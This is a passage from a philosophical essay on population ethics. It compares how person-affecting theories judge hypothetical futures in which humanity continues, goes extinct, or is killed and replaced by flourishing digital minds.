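"Offset" means that *L* can shrink an opposing reason, even to zero, but cannot reverse it. Good new lives can therefore offset bad new lives on both views, but they can offset losses to people who exist either way only on the soft view. Thomas also gives a wide version of each view. The wide versions pair off the new people in the two options as far as their numbers allow, treat differences in average welfare between them like gains and losses to the same people, and count only the surplus people as new.

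Pairwise verdicts can form a circle, and Thomas deals with this by borrowing the "beatpath" method from voting theory. A chain of required choices is only as strong as its weakest link. One option defeats another if the strongest chain leading to it is stronger than any chain leading back, and an option is permissible if nothing defeats it. (Thomas discusses the hard views in his working paper, as extra material beyond the published version.)

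### St Jules's three futures

St Jules tests such rules on a case of replacement by artificial minds. (His A and B are not Parfit's outcomes with the same names.)

| Future | 8 billion living humans | 1 trillion later humans | 10 trillion artificial minds | 1 trillion further minds | Total welfare (trillions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 1,000 each | 1,000 each | never exist | never exist | 1,008 |
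| **A+** | 2,000 each | 2,000 each | 1 each | never exist | 2,026 |
| **B** | 10 each | never exist | 10,000 each | 10,000 each | about 110,000 |

In A+, the minds serve the humans and have lives barely worth living. In B, somebody kills the living humans early, no more humans follow, and the minds flourish. None of the minds is an upload of a human, so the dead do not survive in another form.

St Jules gives verdicts for the choice among all three futures. The next table adds what each rule implies if only A and B are available.

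| View | Only A and B | All three |
|---|---|---|
| Presentism and necessitarianism | A | A+ |
| Dasgupta, fully narrow | A | A+ |
| Dasgupta, wide-ish | A | A |
| Dasgupta, fully wide | B | B |
| Weak actualism, with nonexistence as zero | Either | B |
| Harm minimisation, same individuals only | A | B |
| Harm minimisation, with Meacham's counterparts | B | B |
| Thomas, narrow and hard | A | B |
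| Thomas, narrow and soft | Either | B |
| Thomas, both wide views | B | B |

Presentists and necessitarians count only the 8 billion living humans, since nobody else exists in all three futures. These humans do best in A+. The welfare of the 10 trillion servants doesn't count, although each has a welfare of 1 in A+ and could have had 10,000.

St Jules's verdict on weak actualism depends on counting nonexistence as zero welfare. B is then better than A for the people in B, because 11 trillion of them would not exist in A. If nonexistence cannot be compared with existence, only the living humans' loss counts when comparing A with B, so A is better. Then A+ rules out A, B rules out A+ and A rules out B, so weak actualism forbids every option.

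### How the third option works

In a choice between A and B, the narrow, hard view compares only how the living humans fare. Each of them loses 990 units in B, about 8 trillion in all, so the view requires A. The minds have no claim against A, because they never exist there.

When A+ is added as an option, the same digital minds exist in both A+ and B. Moving from A+ to B would give each of them 9,999 more units, or 99,990 trillion in total. The living humans would lose about 16 trillion, so B is required over A+. But A+ is required over A, because it gives every human in A another 1,000 units, or 1,008 trillion in total. Since A is required over B, the three comparisons form a circle.

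The beatpath method overrides the weakest comparison in the cycle, which is the one that protected the living humans. The chain from A through A+ to B has a strength of 1,008 trillion, while the reason to choose A over B has a strength of 8 trillion. So B is the only permissible option.

Harm minimisation reaches B in fewer steps. With only A and B available, and no counterparts, A involves no harm and B involves 8 trillion units. Once A+ is available, the humans in A fall 1,000 units short of their best possible lives. A then involves 1,008 trillion units of harm, A+ 99,990 trillion and B only 16 trillion.

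### Dasgupta's order of elimination

The wide-ish version of Dasgupta's view avoids this by first removing A+, because B contains the same number of beings (11.008 trillion) and is better. Of the two remaining options, A is better for the living humans.

St Jules says the fully narrow version also recommends A, but his definition implies otherwise. Its first step rules out an option only if it is worse than another option with exactly the same people. A+ contains a trillion later humans who never exist in B, and B contains a trillion further minds who never exist in A+. So the first step eliminates nothing, and the second picks A+, where the living humans have 2,000 each.

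His claim would be correct if A+ and B contained the same people, as they do in the older case he models this one on, by the philosopher Michael Huemer. In Huemer's case, a million people could have 100 each, the same million could have 101 each while 99 million others have 1 each, or all 100 million could have 3 each. The narrow version eliminates the second option and then chooses the first.

The wide-ish version is also sensitive to tiny changes in numbers. As St Jules points out for Huemer's case, adding one person is enough to stop the first step from applying. If B contained one more mind, A+ and B would no longer have equal numbers, and the view would recommend A+. It is hard to believe that one mind among 11 trillion should change the recommendation.

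He proposes a repair whose first step eliminates any option that another option beats on every ranking in some fixed set, such as total and average welfare. This works in Huemer's case, but in the replacement case it eliminates A as well. B has a higher total than A and a higher average (about 9,993 against 1,000), so only B remains after the first step.

St Jules also suggests using a set of critical-level views, on which a new life improves the world only if its welfare is above some threshold. For A to survive, the set would have to include a view with a threshold of about 10,900 or more. On such a view, minds with a welfare of 10,000 each make the world worse by existing. So this suggestion protects the living humans only if the set includes a very demanding standard for a life worth adding.

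### Is this dependence acceptable?

Decision theorists usually accept the independence of irrelevant alternatives, the principle that the choice between two options should not depend on whether a third is available. Meacham thinks that moral permissibility violates this principle, and one of his cases is persuasive. Suppose you can have either no child or a child whose life will be worth 5. Both options are permissible. Then you discover that you could give the same child a life worth 10. Having no child is still permissible, but giving the child the life worth 5 is now wrong.

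Meacham gives a more general argument based on Parfit's mere-addition paradox. Suppose the options are ten people at welfare level 10, ten people at 10 with ten more at 5, and twenty people at 9. When only two of these options are available, it seems permissible either to add the people at 5 or not to add them, wrong to choose that unequal world when everyone could have 9, and wrong to choose twenty people at 9 over ten at 10. If all three judgements still held when all three options were available, no option would be permissible. Meacham concludes that anyone who accepts these judgements must give up independence.

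Some dependence on a third option therefore seems acceptable, but it is harder to accept in St Jules's replacement case than in the case of the child. The child has a complaint against getting 5 because she could have had a life at 10, and her complaint supports giving her more. In the replacement case, the living humans have a complaint against A because they could have had 2,000 under A+ instead of 1,000. Their complaint helps to eliminate A, and they end up with 10. It is perverse to use their claim to a better life as a reason for killing them.

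The complaint also depends on an option that these same views forbid. The humans could have had 2,000 only by creating 10 trillion servants whose lives were far worse than they needed to be. If that option is wrong, the humans have a weak case for saying that A falls short of it.

St Jules defends Dasgupta's order of elimination in a similar way. He imagines himself as one of the original people in Huemer's case and thinks it would be selfish to take the middle option, A+. If they settle for A instead, he says, "We only hurt ourselves relative to A+." The later humans in A cannot agree to this in advance, but they would have little reason to complain that nobody had made them richer by creating badly treated servants.

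Thomas accepts that pairwise verdicts can form a cycle, but he objects to how harm minimisation handles some choices. In a case from Jacob Ross, the first option gives Adam 10 and creates nobody else, the second gives Adam and Eve 20 each, and the third gives Adam −200 and Eve 100. The second wins a pairwise comparison with either alternative. But when all three are available, it does 80 units of harm, because Eve could have had 100, while the first does only 10, because Adam could have had 20. Harm minimisation therefore forbids the best option because of a terrible alternative that nobody should choose.

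Thomas requires that we choose an option if it beats every other option in pairwise comparisons. This requirement seems right, but it can't protect the living humans on his narrow, hard view, because none of St Jules's three futures beats both of the others.

The verdicts that permit the killing in B also depend on the lack of an option in which the living humans have their full lives and the minds then flourish. Suppose we add a gradual version of B, with the living humans at 1,000 and the same 11 trillion minds at 10,000. It is better than B for 8 billion people and worse for nobody, and once it is available, none of the views in the table permits B. But harm minimisation and all four of Thomas's views then require the gradual version, which still has no later humans. The wide-ish version of Dasgupta's view permits either A or the gradual version.

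### Harm minimisation and digital counterparts

Meacham wants harm minimisation to condemn choices like the cheap-energy policy C, although its later humans would not otherwise have existed. So he pairs people across options as "counterparts", a term from the philosopher David Lewis, and treats a person as worse off if her counterpart does better. The pairing has to meet four conditions, which he applies in order:

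1. Nobody has more than one counterpart in another option, and no two people share one.
2. People who exist before the choice are paired with their exact matches, which in practice means themselves.
3. As many people as possible have counterparts.
4. If several pairings remain, use one that gives the option the least harm.

This gives the intended result when the choice is between H and C. H causes 8 billion units of harm, because the people now alive have 80 each instead of 81. C causes 4,000 billion units, because each later human has 40 less than a counterpart in H.

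None of the four conditions mentions species. Meacham limits his theory to beings who matter morally, and in the standing example digital beings do. The 100 billion later humans of H therefore have the 100 billion digital beings of G and K as counterparts, which gives these harms:

| Option | Harm to people now alive | Harm to successors | Total (billions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **H** | None | 40 each | 4,000 |
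| **K** | 50 each | None | 400 |
| **G** | None | None | 0 |
| **E** | None | No successors | 0 |

On Meacham's theory, human continuation (H) is the most harmful of the four options, ten times as harmful as killing everyone now alive (K). G and E are both permissible. If H and K were the only options, K would be obligatory. Meacham allows that his theory considers only welfare and might need additions to account for rights. A right not to be killed would clearly be the first to add.

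Another way to avoid the problem is to restrict which beings can be counterparts. Meacham's conditions are tentative, and Thomas notes that a counterpart relation might link two humans but not a human and a horse. Thomas is responding to Boonin's example of someone who brings a horse into existence instead of a human who would have had higher welfare. That choice does not seem wrong, or at least not as wrong as giving the same individual a worse life. If digital beings are also too different from humans to be their counterparts, H does no harm, while C still does 4,000 billion units of harm when H is the alternative.

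This is the most favourable result for humans that I can find among these views. H is permissible, while killing and cheap energy are both wrong. But G is also permissible, and would be even if the digital beings had lives at 1. The view also requires a reason to distinguish humans from digital beings. The comparison with horses is weak unless digital minds are very alien, because a horse cannot have most of the goods in a human life, but a digital being might have all of them.

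A difficulty remains even if the counterpart relation is right. Harm minimisation can oppose creating any future people even when all of them would have good lives, a point St Jules credits to Michelle Hutchinson. Suppose G has an alternative version in which half the digital beings have 110 and half have 130. Each version does 500 billion units of harm, because 50 billion beings in it could have done better by 10. If the only other option is E, which does no harm, harm minimisation requires extinction. Meacham discusses a small case with the same structure and accepts the result. He suspects that people find it strange only because they still assume independence. I doubt that this fully explains it, because it is strange in itself that having two good ways to create people should make it wrong to create anyone.

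### The other views on the standing example

The next table shows which options are permissible under the rules when the choice is between H and C, between H and K, and among all four original options.

| View | H and C | H and K | H, G, K and E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presentism and necessitarianism | C | H | H, G or E |
| Dasgupta, fully narrow | C | H | H, G or E |
| Dasgupta, wide-ish | H | K | G or E |
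| Weak actualism, with nonexistence as zero | Either | Either | H, G or E |
| Harm minimisation, same individuals only | C | H | H, G or E |
| Harm minimisation, with Meacham's counterparts | H | K | G or E |
| Harm minimisation, with human counterparts only | H | H | H, G or E |
| Thomas, narrow and hard | C | H | H, G or E |
| Thomas, narrow and soft | Either | Either | H, G or E |
| Thomas, both wide views | H | K | G or E |

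No view rejects G, and every view rejects K whenever G is available, because G contains the same individuals and is better for 8 billion of them.

The wide-ish version of Dasgupta's view, which protected humans in St Jules's case, requires K over H here. H and K both contain 108 billion individuals, and K has more total welfare, so H drops out before the interests of living people come into play. In St Jules's case, A survived only because it contained fewer beings than B. (Someone who gives extra weight to equality might judge K worse than H and so escape this result.)

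The views that require H over C also require K over H, except the version of harm minimisation that allows only human counterparts, which compares later humans only with other humans. Parfit's principle about total benefits also requires both choices.

On Thomas's narrow, soft view, the loss to living people is a reason against K, but the digital beings' larger advantage over the humans they replace offsets it completely. Killing everyone is therefore permissible but not required, even when H is the only alternative. The hard view is the better of the two for anyone who thinks that existing people have special protection, but it means accepting C.

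### Gustafsson's case for counting merely possible people

Strong actualism is missing from these tables because its verdicts can depend on which option you will choose. If H comes about, its later humans are actual and the digital beings of G are not. H is then better than G for actual people, if nonexistence counts as zero. If G comes about, the digital beings are actual and G is better. Either succession would be the better one if it happened, so the view gives little guidance to someone still deciding.

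Johan Gustafsson, in *The Need for Merely Possible People* (2024), calls this kind of dependence "normative variance" and treats it as a familiar problem. He argues against the philosopher W. V. Quine's claim that only the interests of actual people matter, which Gustafsson first combines with utilitarianism. His own objection is that ignoring merely possible people can make things worse for actual people.

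One of Gustafsson's cases has two choices in sequence. If you stop at the first, Alice has a welfare of 2 and Bob never exists. If you continue, you then choose between creating Bob, which gives Alice 1 and Bob 7, and turning back without creating him, which gives Alice 3. Gustafsson stipulates that you will stop at the first choice, and that you know you would create Bob if you reached the second.

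At the second choice, Bob would be actual, since you would create him. Creating him gives actual people a total of 8, against 3 for turning back, so you ought to create him. At the first choice, only Alice is actual. You can foresee that continuing would leave her with 1, so you ought to stop and give her 2. But if you had continued and then turned back, Alice would have had 3. She is the only person who exists in either outcome, and following the theory leaves her worse off.

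The case could also apply to a project to build digital minds. People now alive would gain most by starting the project and abandoning it halfway. But they know that if they started, they would finish it for the sake of the minds, so they refuse to start. They lose the benefits of the research, even though no digital mind ever exists.

An actualist might reply that the trouble comes from the stipulation about the second choice. If you would turn back there, Bob would never be actual, and turning back would be right because Alice would have 3 instead of 1. An actualist can therefore follow a better plan. But under actualism, creating Bob would be equally right if that is what you would do, so the theory gives no reason to prefer the plan that is better for Alice.

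Gustafsson considers another reply, that what you ought to do now depends on what you could do later, not on what you would do. On this view, you should continue, hoping to turn back. This avoids the problem in the two-choice case, but Gustafsson constructs a three-choice case in which the problem returns. There, the theory requires a series of steps that leaves Alice alone at −1, when she could have been alone at 1. No available series of choices would comply with the theory throughout.

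Another of his cases is a problem for necessitarians. You can leave Alice as the only person, at 3, or take a step that guarantees Bob's existence. After that step, you can give Alice 2 and Bob 5, or Alice 4 and Bob 1. Bob is not a necessary person at the start, but he becomes one once his existence is certain, and you would then have to choose the option that gives him 5. Foreseeing this, you leave Alice at 3, although she could have had 4.

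Gustafsson counts this result against actualism, but it seems defensible to me. Alice could have had 4 only if you had created Bob and then treated him badly. St Jules justifies choosing A with the same kind of foresight. The humans should not create the servants of A+, because once those minds exist, the humans would owe them much better lives. The case in which Alice is alone in both outcomes is a much stronger objection to actualism, because nobody else's interests can explain why she should be worse off.

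If the objection succeeds, the interests of merely possible people must count in some way. The unborn humans of H would then have a claim, but the digital beings of G would have a larger one. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve's view that never existing can be worse for someone has the same implication.

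## Whether leaving no successors is a loss

The rules for choosing among several options all permit E, the future without successors. Many people find this harder to accept than a change in who the successors are. To test whether extinction is bad apart from its effects on living people, philosophers describe extinctions that don't harm them, such as Parfit's case in which people live for a thousand years but have no children.

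*The Heart of the Problem with Longtermism* (Bramble 2023) quotes a less extravagant version from Temkin, in which a pill gives everyone a wonderful life of 120 years and humanity ends with them. Temkin thinks this would be much worse than everyone living 80 years and humanity continuing for countless centuries. If one unit of welfare is one good year, the pill raises the people now alive in E from 80 units each to 120. They gain 320 billion units in total, but the later humans of H, whose lives would have contained 8,000 billion, never exist. On the narrow principle, only the gain counts, so taking the pill is better, as in Parfit's case.

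The British philosopher Jonathan Glover describes a similar case, in which a pill makes everyone now alive as well off as possible but infertile. In *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition?*, Roberts (2025) assigns existing people a wellbeing of 10 each if they all take the pill and 8 each if many of them refuse. A much larger number of later people would have 10 each, but only if enough people refuse. Roberts warns that the case is hard to imagine properly, because it is hard to believe that everyone would be better off in a world where nobody could have a baby or enjoy anyone else's.

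But if the pill is better for everyone alive and taking it still makes things worse, McMahan concludes, it must be worse because of the people who could have had good lives and now never will. On this view, those possible people matter for their own sakes, and E is a loss because they never get to live.

Bramble rejects the explanation. He imagines a distant utopia whose members have nothing left to discover or accomplish and unanimously decide to have no children and "go out on a high". He sees nothing to regret in this, although it prevents trillions of happy lives, so he infers that the loss of such lives can't be what makes other extinctions bad. He thinks people who find those extinctions bad for humanity as well as for their victims are mistaking sadness for badness. In his view, it is deeply sad when someone throws out the treasured possessions of an old woman who died with no living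 friends or relatives, but throwing them out makes nothing worse.

The utopia differs from the pill cases in that its history is complete and its members want it to end. A reader who feels no regret may be responding to either difference. Still, anyone who thinks every happy life adds value has to say that the utopians give up an enormous amount of value, and few people will feel that they do.

In Bramble's other case, which is closer to the choice between E and G, you have a wand that can create trillions of happy beings in a part of the universe so remote that nobody will ever meet them. He thinks you do nothing bad if you put the wand down and get on with your life. That seems right, but it is a judgement about conduct. Someone could agree with it and still think the universe would have been better with those beings in it, just as Boonin thinks some permissible choices make things go much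 worse.

### When neutrality cancels a harm

The simplest way to deny that E is a loss is to say that adding good lives leaves the world exactly as good as before. E is then as good as both H and G, so H and G must be equally good, even though the successors in G have 50 percent more welfare than those in H. A narrow theorist may accept this because the successors are different beings. But Broome's comparison of G with a version in which the same digital beings have only 60 each has already shown that H and G cannot be equally good.

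Neutrality therefore has to be something weaker, and the usual candidate is incomparability. Two outcomes are incomparable if neither is better and they are not equally good. A career in music may be neither better nor worse than one in law, and this may still be true after a small rise in lawyers' pay. In the same way, E could be incomparable with both versions of G, even though one version is better than the other. Some theories, called critical-range views, include this kind of relation. According to an abstract on PhilPeople, an online directory of philosophers and their work, these views count an extra life as an improvement only if its welfare exceeds a certain range. A life within the range makes the new population incommensurable with the old one.

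Broome objects that neutrality of this kind is "greedy", because it can cancel real harms. Compared with E, the killing in K takes 50 units from each of 8 billion people, which is bad, and adds 100 billion digital beings, which is supposed to be neutral. A bad change combined with a neutral one ought to be bad overall. Yet a short argument leads to the opposite result:

1. The version of G with digital lives at 60 is not worse than E, because adding good lives is neutral.
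2. K is better than that version. The same individuals exist in both, and in K the living lose 400 billion units while the digital beings gain 6,000 billion.
3. If K were worse than E, the version of G at 60 would be worse still, which contradicts the first step.

So K is not worse than E, and the neutral addition has cancelled out the loss of 8 billion half-lives. Broome has the same worry about climate change, which will kill people and change the size of later populations.

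A defender could reject the second step by refusing to weigh early deaths against gains to other beings. But the argument also works if the living lose only one unit each, and refusing to weigh so small a loss looks much less reasonable. The alternatives are to follow Temkin and give up the transitivity of "better than", or to let the ranking of two futures depend on which other futures are available.

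### McMahan and Roberts on people who never exist

Melinda Roberts, a philosopher at the College of New Jersey, lets the ranking of futures depend on which futures are available. Her position, restricted neutrality, is that a future with additional happy people is exactly as good as one without them, provided that no available future would be better for any of those people. If engineers could give the digital beings a wellbeing level of either 120 or 60, then creating them at 60 is worse than creating them at 120 and also worse than not creating them. If 60 is the best anyone could do for them, creating them is neither better nor worse than not creating them.

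This also blocks the argument about K. Once K is available, the digital beings with 60 could have had 120, so restricted neutrality no longer implies that their future is as good as E, and the argument's first step fails. The drawback is that the ranking of two futures can change when a third becomes possible. Roberts (2017), in *Is a person-affecting solution to the nonidentity problem impossible?*, defends this dependence against two objections and treats it as essential to her solution to the nonidentity problem.

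In her 2025 paper, she responds to McMahan's *Human Extinction and the Morality of Procreation* (2024), in which he calls extinction the worst practically possible outcome. She accepts the three premises she finds in his explanation: merely possible people matter for their own sakes, they matter whether or not they ever exist, and coming into existence with a good life benefits the person who lives it. She goes further than McMahan on the last point, holding that existence can be *better* for someone than never existing.

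Roberts argues that it does not follow that E is bad, because McMahan also needs the premise that a person's losses count equally in every future, including futures where that person never exists. Roberts denies this premise with her loss distinction thesis, under which a loss counts against a future only if the person who suffers it does or will exist there. The thesis rests on her existence condition, which holds that one future is worse than another only if somebody who does or will exist in the first would have been better off in some available future, not necessarily the one under comparison. This condition is necessary but not sufficient, so other principles must settle whether a future that meets it is worse.

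McMahan's main argument against such a distinction starts from the fact that nearly everyone thinks the misery a child would suffer is a reason not to create her. If a miserable child's interests count before she exists, a happy child's interests should count as well, since just as much is at stake for her. Roberts agrees that the two children have the same moral status, but thinks a loss counts against a possible world only if the person who suffers it exists in that world. The miserable child's loss therefore counts against the world where she is created, while the happy child's loss doesn't count because it occurs only in the world where she never exists.

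Roberts says that McMahan cannot assume her distinction is false without begging the question. This is fair, but she gives only modest support for thinking it true. Having granted that never existing is worse for the happy child, she needs a reason to ignore that loss. She appeals mainly to examples. People have no duty to have children but ought to treat any they have well, and nobody can make up for abandoning a helpless kitten by breeding twenty happy ones. The kitten example is good evidence that new lives do not compensate for mistreating existing ones, but much weaker evidence that a world without kittens lacks nothing, because McMahan could accept the first claim and reject the second.

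McMahan acknowledges a problem with his position. If the reason to create a well-off person is weak, so is the reason to prevent extinction, but a strong reason would also support a duty to have children far more often than most people will accept. Roberts adds that if extinction is the worst outcome, it may be right to make everyone now alive much worse off for a tiny chance that the species survives for ever.

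### Which losses count in the four futures

The next table shows what each group loses in each future, compared with the best of the four futures for that group. Never existing counts as zero.

| Future | Losses to those who exist in it | Losses to those who never exist in it | All losses (billions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **H** | None | 120 for each digital being | 12,000 |
| **G** | None | 80 for each later human | 8,000 |
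| **K** | 50 for each person now alive | 80 for each later human | 8,400 |
| **E** | None | 80 for each later human and 120 for each digital being | 20,000 |

On Roberts's view, only the losses in the second column matter, so K is the only future that can be worse than another, and H, G and E are equally good. The absence of human or digital successors is not a loss that matters on this view, so neither kind needs to make up for the absence of the other.

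If we accept McMahan's missing premise that all losses count equally, E, the empty future, is by far the worst of the four outcomes. But H then involves greater losses than K, because 100 billion digital beings miss out on lives at 120. The premise therefore makes human continuation worse than a massacre followed by the creation of happy digital beings, unless killing counts for more than the welfare it destroys. Discounting existential losses reduces this problem only up to a point, as was true of McMahan's own discount on existential benefits.

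The philosopher Tomi Francis argues that good lives make the world better, without assuming that the unborn lose anything. Applying the argument here requires a middle option, in which the people now alive and the same 100 billion digital beings all have 81 units. This is better than E, because everyone now alive gains one unit and all the digital beings have good lives. G is better than the middle option, because the living lose 8 billion units in total while the digital beings gain 3,900 billion. So, if "better than" is transitive, G is better than E. The same argument with humans in place of digital beings would imply that a flourishing human future is also better than E.

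Roberts can resist the first step. She discusses a case with three possible outcomes. In the first, one person exists alone and has 10. In the second, that person has 12 and a second person has 1. In the third, both have 5. She thinks the first outcome is at least as good as the second, because the second person could have had much more than 1. Likewise, the digital beings in the middle option could have had 120, so that option may not be better than E. But this reply is less convincing here than in her case, because the second person there might be an organ donor or a slave, while the digital beings have 81 like everyone else. This hardly seems like mistreatment serious enough to make an empty future just as good.

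### Thornley's dilemma

Many defenders of person-affecting views avoid these arguments by giving up claims about which outcomes are better. They say only that, other things being equal, people may create happy lives but need not. Thornley's *A Non-Identity Dilemma for Person-Affecting Views* argues against every view that accepts this claim. The dilemma begins with a choice between two possible people and then adds options.

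| Case | Options |
|---|---|
| One-Shot Non-Identity | Create Amy at 1, or create Bobby at 100 |
| Expanded Non-Identity | Create Amy at 1, or Bobby at 100, or both at 10 |
| Two-Shot Non-Identity | First create Amy at 1 or nobody, then create Bobby at 100 or nobody |

Thornley calls a view narrow if it permits creating either Amy or Bobby in the first case, and wide if it requires creating Bobby. Unlike Parfit's wide principle, these wide views give no reason to create Bobby rather than nobody. They only prohibit creating Amy instead of him.

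Narrow views face a problem when the third option, creating both Amy and Bobby, becomes available. If creating only Amy is still permissible, people may do so even though creating both would be better for Amy, add only a good life and make everyone equal. If creating both is permissible, people may reduce Bobby's welfare from 100 to 10 to give someone else a mediocre life. If the only permissible choice is to create just Bobby, then adding the third option makes it wrong to create just Amy, even though the third option is itself wrong. Thornley compares this last result to a story about the philosopher Sidney Morgenbesser, who ordered apple pie rather than blueberry, then switched to blueberry when he heard that there was also cherry.

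The same structure appears if humans and digital beings could share the planet. Suppose that if they share it, the people now alive have 80, as in H and G, and 100 billion later humans and 100 billion digital beings have 90 each. Sharing is better than H for the later humans and worse for nobody. But G is better than sharing for the digital beings, who have 120 in G, and worse for nobody who exists in both. If an option is wrong whenever another beats it in a pairwise comparison, H and sharing are both wrong, while G and E remain permissible. Adding the option of sharing would make it wrong to have only human successors, even though sharing would itself be wrong.

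The narrow theorist can respond in two ways. She could permit sharing, which makes the digital beings worse off but still leaves them with very good lives. Thornley's objection to this is strongest when the loss is as large as Bobby's, so it is weaker here. Or she could continue to permit H by adopting Roberts's looser form of restricted neutrality, which ignores better options that are themselves morally impermissible. If sharing is wrong because of what it does to the digital beings, this form ignores it, and H is permissible again. She would then have to accept the first of Thornley's three implications, but that seems better than letting a forbidden option determine whether H is permissible.

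Wide views avoid this trouble but have difficulty with choices made in sequence. Suppose someone creates Amy and later declines to create Bobby. Each choice is permissible on its own, but together they lead to an outcome that wide views forbid when a single choice produces it. Thornley imagines two levers. Pulling the left one creates Amy, and pulling the right one prevents Bobby. If a wide view permits pulling them one after the other, it still forbids pulling them when they are tied together, even though the outcome for Amy and Bobby is the same.

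If the view forbids the sequence, what people may do now depends on what they did in the past. A friend who asks whether to have a child would need to describe all her earlier decisions about having children. If she once declined to have a child who would have been even happier, she must not have this one, however wonderful its life would be. Thornley also considers views on which permissibility depends on what a person foresaw or intended at the first choice, and replies that foresight and intentions make no difference to those whose lives are at stake.

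A world government might first decide whether to have later humans at welfare level 80, and some years afterwards whether to create digital beings at level 120. A wide view that treats humans and digital beings alike forbids choosing the humans over the digital beings in a single vote. If it permits the same result in two votes, whether rejecting digital successors is wrong depends on when the votes are held. If it forbids the result either way, then once people have had human descendants, they also have to create the digital beings.

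Olle Risberg suggested to Thornley that tying the levers matters because it removes two options, creating both Amy and Bobby and creating neither. On this suggestion, creating only Amy might be acceptable when those options exist. Thornley replies with a case involving four buttons, one for each combination. Risberg's suggestion would permit pressing the button for Amy alone even though the button for Bobby alone is available, which is the choice wide views were meant to rule out.

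A better solution is to judge whole plans by the options still open. Before anyone is created, the plan to create only Amy is wrong because it is possible to create only Bobby. Once Amy exists, creating only Bobby is no longer possible, and declining to create him is permissible. Any wrong lay in the earlier failure to make a better plan. Permissibility still depends on the past under this view, but the same is true of ordinary duties. For example, someone who has made a promise has fewer permissible options than someone who hasn't. The comparison is imperfect because a broken promise gives somebody a complaint, while neither Amy nor Bobby has one here.

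PhilPeople lists the paper as forthcoming in the *Australasian Journal of Philosophy*, with a revised abstract that calls the argument "a dilemma over trilemmas". If the argument succeeds, people have to create good lives when doing so makes nobody worse off, and choosing E over H or G is wrong. Thornley sees this as a reason to do more to prevent human extinction. But the conclusion concerns good lives in general, so it supports digital successors as much as human ones, and it doesn't determine how much living people should sacrifice for either.

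### The risk of miserable successors

The cases so far assume that all the successors have good lives. Most person-affecting views include the procreation asymmetry, which makes it wrong to create miserable people because they would be miserable, but not wrong to leave happy people uncreated. Pummer (2024), in *Future Suffering and the Non-Identity Problem*, explains the difference by asking whether anyone would have a complaint against an act from their own point of view. If you could press a button to create Eve, who would have sixty happy years, and you don't press it, she has no complaint because she never exists. If you press another button that creates Zeke, who will suffer for sixty years, he does have a complaint.

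The asymmetry applies in the same way to human and digital successors. Suppose that 1 per cent of the later humans in H, a billion people, have lives at −50. All 50 billion units of their misery count against H. The same share of such lives among the digital beings in G would count equally against G, and a 3 per cent share would count three times as much. Experts in Caviola and Saad's survey disagreed about whether digital welfare would be positive overall, so the risk of misery could easily be greater in G. But if digital minds were less prone to misery than humans, the asymmetry would favour digital successors.

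Taken strictly, the asymmetry also favours E over both, because the miserable lives count against having successors and the happy ones count for nothing. McMahan uses this result against the asymmetry. He imagines that we could populate a distant planet with a great many people, certain that most would have good lives and a small proportion would have bad ones. If happiness gives no reason to create anyone, we ought to leave the planet empty, a conclusion he thinks is clearly wrong.

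Roberts agrees that populating the planet is permissible, but she denies that some people's happiness makes up for the misery of others. She argues that existence is a gamble for each possible settler, with a high chance of a good life and a low chance of a bad one. A parent may take a similar gamble for an existing child who would otherwise have a life at zero wellbeing. Roberts holds that the choice to populate the planet is justified, even though she accepts that the actual outcome, with miserable people in it, is worse than an empty planet.

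This defence works for H and G if the odds are good for every successor. It works equally well whether 1 per cent of digital beings are sure to suffer or there is a 1 per cent chance that a design fault makes all of them suffer, because each of them faces the same risk. It fails if the makers know in advance who will suffer. Suppose a company builds most of its digital minds for pleasant work and a few of a different design for work they will hate. The second kind do not have good odds, and on Roberts's view the happiness of the first kind can't justify creating them.

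Pummer extends the usual asymmetry to suffering within good lives. In one of his examples, a person would have sixty years of happiness and six months of suffering. Her life would be well worth living, but the six months would still give a reason against creating her. Pummer calls this a *requiring* reason, one that can make it wrong to act otherwise. Her happiness gives only a *permitting* reason, which can make it acceptable to create her but never obligatory. He compares this to a case where someone can stop a boulder from crushing a stranger only by losing both legs. The stranger's life gives a strong requiring reason to help, but the loss of the rescuer's legs gives a permitting reason not to.

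This allows him to condemn some choices that are worse for nobody, including a climate policy that leaves different people with more suffering in their lives. It also means that the 80 and 120 in the running example are not enough to decide between H and G, because they are net figures. Suppose a human's 80 is 100 units of happiness minus 20 of suffering, and a digital being's 120 is 125 minus 5. The later humans then suffer 2,000 billion units in total and the digital beings 500 billion, which is a requiring reason to choose G. If the 120 is instead 160 minus 40, the digital beings suffer 4,000 billion units and the requiring reason favours H, although the digital lives are still much better on balance.

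E contains no successors and so none of this suffering, which is a requiring reason to choose it over both. Pummer does not want to forbid people from having children, and he relies on the children's happiness to make creating them permissible. He doesn't deny that there is moral pressure to avoid extinction, but he thinks it must come from something other than the happiness of those who would otherwise never exist.

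## What people now alive stand to lose or gain

A sudden extinction kills people and leaves them without successors, and the deaths matter on every person-affecting view. If one unit is one good year, as in Temkin's pill case, the killing in K takes 400 billion years of life from people now alive. Lowering the chance of such killing by one percentage point would save 80 million lives on average, which justifies a great deal of effort even if people not yet born don't count.

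The total view adds the 8,000 billion units of the later humans in H, twenty times the loss to people now alive. Someone who replaces the total view with the narrow principle therefore keeps only about a twentieth of the case against human extinction. Possible benefits to living people could also compensate for the remaining loss. A gamble that might kill them, but might instead give them far more than 50 further years, could be in their interest.

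### Living into the far future

Nick Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003) considers how a utilitarian should view extinction if they count only people who exist now or will exist whatever we do. If nobody now alive will see the far future, each of them would lose about 40 years of life to extinction. But a breakthrough in life extension might come within their lifetimes, and technological forecasts have been too unreliable to put its probability below, say, 1 per cent. If it came, some of them might share in the resources of many star systems.

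Suppose each person now alive has a 1 per cent chance of a million further good years. Each then gains 10,000 expected years, and together they gain 80 trillion, ten times the welfare of the later humans in H. This assumes that the millionth year is as good as the first. Bostrom noted that wealth has limited value for people as they are now (Bill Gates does not seem vastly happier than people of modest means), but he thought future technology could turn resources into expanded minds and much longer lives.

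On these assumptions, a person-affecting utilitarian has an enormous stake both in avoiding extinction and in reaching a good future soon. A total utilitarian can accept a delay of many centuries if it makes a good future slightly more likely, but someone who counts only people now alive cannot, because those people would all be dead by then.

In *Prudential Longtermism*, Gustafsson and Kosonen calculate how likely life extension must be before the far future matters most to somebody alive today. At the death rate of Americans aged 30, about 0.13 per cent a year, a person who never aged could expect to live about 770 years. If a treatment that stops ageing has more than an 8 per cent chance of working for her, most of her expected years lie more than a century ahead. They conclude that people who care about the far future because they may live to see it should fund research on ageing and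 accept greater risks from AI, since fast progress makes life extension more likely to arrive before they die.

### Bostrom's surgery comparison

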